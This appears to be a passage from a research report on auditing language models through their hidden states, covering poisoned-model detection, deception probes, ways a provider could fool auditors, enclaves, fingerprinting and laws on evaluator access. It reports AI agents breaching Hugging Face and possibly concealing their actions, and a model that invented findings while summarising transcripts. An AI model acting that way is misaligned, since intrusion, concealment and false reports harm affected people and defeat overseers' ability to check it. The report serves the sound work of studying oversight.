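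These results measure what the agent achieved with the tools, not how much information the hidden states contain. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent ignored or could not separate from noise. A human specialist might have used that evidence better. Some of the best-performing black-box tools need more control than an ordinary chat interface provides.

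*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) found no benefit from internal states in another kind of audit, where the auditor has to identify which task an attacker poisoned during fine-tuning. The researchers ranked 141 candidate tasks in each of 108 poisoned models. A method based on next-token probabilities did better than white-box signals that compared the fine-tuned model's internal states with those of the original. The white-box signals ranked every poisoned task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison. The paper calls the probability-based method black-box, but it requires these probabilities from both the fine-tuned model and the original, which many closed-model customers can't get.

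*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), however, reports substantial bias in cases where a black-box test found little. Its method involves changing the hidden states and observing how the predictions respond, so auditors must be able to edit those states, not just record them. A different black-box test then supported the findings. This suggests that the first test was poor, and that some of the benefit of internal access could come from showing auditors which outputs to test.

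Goyal and colleagues also cite a study by Avi Parrack and colleagues in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box detectors. Together, the comparisons suggest that an auditor should ask for internal access when the outputs lack the necessary information, as with identically worded denials. More and better queries may be enough to check a claim about the outputs themselves.

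### The missing head-to-head test

Nobody appears to have compared topological measurements, linear probes and black-box tests on the same audit task. Fay and colleagues compared barcodes with linear classifiers, but the barcodes were used to classify groups of prompts and the linear classifiers to classify single prompts. *Rift* (2026) comes closer by testing both a linear probe and a geometric measure, the residual rank of the hidden states, on lies. However, residual rank is neither a barcode nor a token graph, and the tests used small models and mostly lies the models were instructed to tell. The probe scored a perfect 1.0 on new subjects, but the paper acknowledges that the probe may have been detecting the prompt template.

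A sound comparison would need a task on which linear probes don't already score near the maximum. The instructed lies in Liars' Bench are unsuitable because a logistic regression on one full hidden layer already scored 0.994 or more on every model in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. The identically worded denials are difficult enough, but they are only a few tokens long, which is too short to form a measurable token cloud.

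The *AuditBench* models would be a better choice because they are public and researchers know what is wrong with each one. The task would be to decide whether a model has any hidden behaviour, using a prompt cloud from the same 4,096 prompts for every model. The researchers would also need 56 clean models with the same amount of harmless fine-tuning, because otherwise a detector could succeed just by recognising fine-tuning. Some of the clean models should have harmless but odd habits, like those in the sandbagging game. At the rate assumed in the earlier estimates, running all 112 models on 500-token prompts would take about 22 hours of processor time.

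Each method should use the same prompts and the same labelled models:

| Method | Why to include it |
|---|---|
| An investigator that uses only text | Shows what an auditor can do without internal access |
| A classifier of log-probabilities | Shows how much limited grey-box access adds |
| A linear probe on each cloud's average hidden state | Gives the standard white-box method the same number of prompts |
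| Average distance and variance of the cloud | Shows whether simple geometry is enough |
| A small nonlinear classifier of the hidden states | Separates the value of topology from that of nonlinearity |
| Barcodes and intrinsic dimension | Tests the measurements in question |

The nonlinear classifier matters because a barcode is itself a nonlinear function of the hidden states. If the barcode beats a linear probe, the improvement may come from that nonlinearity rather than from the loops. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes for detecting lies, so researchers could reuse those designs. They should also add the barcode features to the best simpler classifier and check whether the combination does better than that classifier alone.

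The researchers should choose the layers and settings in advance and test the detectors on behaviours that were not in the training data. All four versions of a behaviour would have to be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a detector trained on one flattering model could recognise another without being able to detect any other hidden behaviour. A team that doesn't know which models are clean should run the final test and report how many flawed models each method catches at a fixed rate of false alarms.

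Even 112 models would allow only a rough comparison of methods. If each model appears in the test data once and a method has an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.88. The true uncertainty would be greater because the four versions of each behaviour are related. Testing the methods on the same models would make differences between them easier to detect, but an AUROC advantage of 0.01 or 0.02 would still be weak evidence that one method is better.

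If the barcodes add nothing on unfamiliar behaviours, auditors could request less access, asking the developer for one average hidden state per model and layer instead of the whole cloud.

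## Ways to measure a closed model without releasing it

The provider could run the measurement on its own machines and send the auditor only the result, so the auditor might not need to receive any hidden states.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether broken paths in token graphs reveal a closed model's hallucinations. The auditor collects 1,000 answers that the model wrote from supplied passages, and people label the hallucinated ones. The provider then feeds each passage and answer back through the model, builds the minimum spanning tree of the hidden states at one layer, and finds the path between a name in the answer and the corresponding name in the passage. For each answer, the provider returns only the lowest cosine similarity on that path. The auditor compares these numbers with the labels, which the provider never sees.

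This proposal depends on four premises:

1. The numbers reveal little about the model's weights or its users.
2. The provider can't recognise the auditor's texts and treat them specially.
3. The numbers come from the model that customers actually use.
4. The measurement has a known error rate.

### How each premise can fail

A single summary reveals very little about the model. A cosine rounded to two decimals has 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits. 1,000 cosines take up less than 1 KB, while the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 GB.

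Many summaries together can reveal much more than one. A barcode of two points has one finite bar, whose length is the distance between the points. With 100 prompts, an auditor could request the barcodes of all 4,950 pairs and get every distance in the cloud, enough to reconstruct its shape. To prevent this, the provider would have to set a minimum cloud size. It would also have to limit the overlap between clouds, because comparing two large clouds that differ by one point can reveal something about that point.

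Differential privacy offers more formal protection. The provider adds enough random noise to the result to mask the effect of any single item, and the amount depends on the measurement. Replacing one of N hidden states changes the average cosine by at most 4/N, or about 0.001 for 4,096 prompts. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 would give a common level of protection and barely affect the result.

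Connectivity is much harder to protect. Suppose two groups of 125 tokens are connected only through one other token. Removing that token lowers the share of connected pairs from 100% to about 50%, so noise large enough to hide that drop would make the connectivity rate useless.

The second premise is vulnerable because ordinary customers don't ask for barcodes or path cosines. A provider that receives such a request can tell it is being audited, and a dishonest one could run the texts through a specially prepared model. The auditor can make this harder by first sending the prompts through ordinary customer accounts and then asking for the measurements. This works only if, before the auditor asks, the provider has recorded something about the original hidden states that it can't change later.

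The third premise can fail even if the provider does every calculation correctly, because it could use an older or compressed version of the model. Checking the model's answers can't rule this out. The earlier example with two cancelling layers showed that two models can give identical outputs and have different token graphs, so a provider could in principle keep a second model with the same outputs and a more reassuring geometry. In Goyal and colleagues' simulation of falsified responses, auditors who saw only predictions did no better than chance. A reliable check has to cover the weights or the hidden states.

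The fourth premise is a scientific question that secure hardware can't settle. All 1,000 numbers could be genuine and still be unrelated to hallucination. The auditor can use the labels to test whether they are related, but only for one model and one kind of text. If 100 of the answers are hallucinated and the detector catches 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 83% to 94%.

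The auditor and the provider also have to agree on the layer beforehand. If someone tries a worthless measurement at 80 layers, the best AUROC would be about 0.57 by luck, assuming the layers give independent results. The auditor can add some controls to the inputs, such as shuffled texts. The provider would have to generate any random clouds with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states, because the auditor doesn't know either quantity.

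### Sending the program to the model

Researchers already measure open-weight models remotely with NNsight, a software library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that runs large models on shared servers. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described both in 2024. The process has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a short program that refers to parts of the model by name, such as the output of layer 24, and marks the values to save.
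2. NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to the server, which has already loaded the model.
3. The server runs the model on the researcher's text and carries out each operation when the model reaches the relevant layer. The operations can read the hidden states or change them.
4. The server sends back the saved values.

A provider could offer de facto white-box access to a closed model. The auditor could first develop the whole measurement on an open model.

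The provider would need to add a filter, because in step 1 a researcher can mark the hidden states themselves for saving. The provider could review the program and let only rounded cosines leave the server. Rounding stops a researcher from hiding other information in the later digits of the results.

Remote execution protects a closed model's weights, but the auditor has to trust that the provider used the right ones. Nobody outside the company can check the server's results by running the same program elsewhere, as they could with an open-weight model.

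### Computing inside an enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It can also prove which program it is running. For this, it uses a hash, a short string of characters that in practice changes whenever any part of a file changes. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a measurement program, and each inspects its code.
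2. The enclave loads the program and signs its hash with a key that the chip maker built into the processor. Both sides check the signature and the hash.
3. The provider sends the weights and the auditor sends the texts, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave computes the cosines and releases the rounded results with a hash of the weights. It then erases everything else.

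An agreed program runs all the auditor's texts through the model without showing the weights to the auditor or the texts to the provider. Hiding the texts is particularly useful when the auditor's questions are sensitive, as in tests of knowledge about biological weapons. Because the same program handles every text, it is also very hard for the provider to treat individual texts differently.

But the provider still chooses which weights to load. If it published a hash of the weights when it released the model, the auditor can confirm that the enclave used the same file. This doesn't show that customers' answers come from that file. To show that, the provider would have to serve customers from enclaves as well, or use another method to link their answers to the file.

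Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, in some cases by tampering with the hardware. In an audit on the provider's premises, the provider would have physical access to the hardware, so the auditor's texts and the enclave's signature would be most at risk.

### Checking which model produced an answer

Hidden states can help identify which model wrote an answer. TOPLOC, a method developed by Jack Min Ong and colleagues in 2025, stores a compact fingerprint of the largest values in a model's final hidden states as the model writes. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. Someone with the weights can later run the same text through the model and compare its hidden states with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences between processors.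 In the developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

An auditor could combine such fingerprints with prompts sent through ordinary accounts. The provider would store a fingerprint for every request and regularly publish a hash of the collection, so that it couldn't replace any fingerprints afterwards. The auditor would wait for that hash before revealing which requests belonged to the audit. A checker with access to the weights would then rerun those requests, compare the fingerprints and build the token graphs.

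The checker could check just a random sample of requests. If the provider had used a different model for 5% of all requests, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution.

However, fingerprints of the final hidden states alone would not detect cheating with the twin model, because its final hidden states match the original's. The fingerprints would have to include the layer that the auditor wants to measure, which is another reason to choose that layer in advance.

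Whoever checks a fingerprint needs the weights, so fingerprinting still requires an enclave or a trusted person inside the company. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. It is a cryptographic certificate that someone carried out a calculation correctly on secret data, and anyone can check it without learning the data. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove a complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 KB.

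At 15 minutes each, proofs for the auditor's 1,000 texts would take about ten days on one such machine, and longer for larger models. The provider would also need to prove that it had built the graph correctly from the hidden states. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore more practical for checking a small sample than for monitoring all requests.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In practice, outside investigators have simply visited the company and looked at what it showed them. The best-documented case came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

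OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice. Their access improved each time:

| Visit in 2026 | Agent transcripts | Limit on AI analysis, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285, chosen by OpenAI for signs of the intrusion | 40 million |
| August 5–6 | The same set | 180 million |
| August 15–16 | A further, overlapping set of 1,196 | 400 million |

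The two sides had agreed on seven questions, such as how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they concealed their actions. The scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The researchers could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers found that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases that the report points out.

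The researchers couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Their two main sources were the agents' messages and the transcripts, neither of which contains hidden states. This loss may have been avoidable, because a company that keeps a model's weights can feed old transcripts back through the model and record its hidden states without letting it write anything or use any tools. That is much safer than letting outsiders question a model that has just taken part in an attack. But any gaps in the transcripts would carry over to the results, and most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity.

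The investigation also offers a way to check evidence that a company supplies. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and searched for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of hidden states could similarly send requests in secret through ordinary accounts, then check whether the provider's results include them.

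Brundage and colleagues also suggest protecting secrets by having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This approach has drawbacks. In the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. A token graph or barcode has the advantage of coming from a fixed calculation that someone else can repeat.

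Because the access was voluntary, it may also have affected the report. The researchers acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, also checked its main findings. But OpenAI had engaged them for its own inquiry, so they were not independent investigators in the same sense.

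### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to a more permanent arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that all frontier AI companies give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access.

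Anthropic's first partner is the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work that includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Evaluators will be able to observe models during training and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's could see hidden states, but that depends on which employee, because a researcher who studies a model's internals needs very different access from a salesperson. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. For geometric measurements, a useful agreement would name the models and layers that evaluators may examine and give them the right to publish agreed summaries.

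The other difficulty is independence. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the conditions embedded evaluators should meet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture doesn't appear to meet this condition. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced another partnership, in which the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude.

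Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's evaluation work, although it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. It is in talks with METR, which would use its own money. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Provider-computed summaries could combine the embedded evaluators' access with the outside auditors' independence. An outside auditor would choose the texts and write the program, and an embedded evaluator would run it and confirm which model was used. This would keep the weights from the outside auditor and prevent the embedded evaluator from choosing easy tests. The arrangement would still need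 a way to stop the embedded evaluator from altering the results, such as an enclave's signature or a second evaluator from another organisation.

### What the law lets outsiders demand

The European Union has the broadest legal power. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose AI model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can use this power to check compliance when a provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. It can appoint independent experts to examine the model, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

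The detailed rules for Article 92 clearly cover hidden states, though the article itself doesn't mention them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lists access to model weights, access to the infrastructure that runs the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". With the first two, the Commission's experts could compute any of the graphs or barcodes themselves. The third would also let them change hidden states while the model runs. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

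The regulation also addresses two of the four premises. The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, which makes it harder for the provider to learn what the experts are testing. Providers must also ensure that no technical constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. Neither rule guarantees that the examined model is the one customers use, but an expert with access to the hosting infrastructure could check that directly.

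When it chooses experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A company with Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic would have to explain them, but it wouldn't be excluded automatically. Only the Commission has these powers, so a university researcher or non-profit can't use Article 92 to demand hidden states on their own initiative.

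The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives outside evaluators a larger role. It sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give them adequate access. The examples of such access include activations, which cover hidden states, as well as gradients and logits.

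A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. It can also decline to sign the code and show in another way that it complies with the law. Because access to activations is only one example of adequate access, a company could also argue that a particular evaluation doesn't require it.

In the United States, the main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report safety incidents and publish information about their models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The auditor would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic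 risk acceptable. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, explains that under the bill the government would license competing organisations and could revoke a licence if their work proved unreliable. The bill leaves the choice of method open, so a licensed auditor might use hidden states, but these descriptions of it don't mention a specific right to obtain them. Auditors might also spend most of their time on documents and interviews, because the bill would require them to judge safety protocols.

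Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026, and that one of its sponsors hoped for a hearing in November. The bill came from a wider package that would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to report only critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly and limits to behaviour outside an evaluation. Under that definition, the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger the requirement because it began during an evaluation. Even when a developer does report an incident, the report doesn't give outsiders access to hidden states.

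The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor working under it would get hidden states, or summaries computed from them, only if the company agreed.
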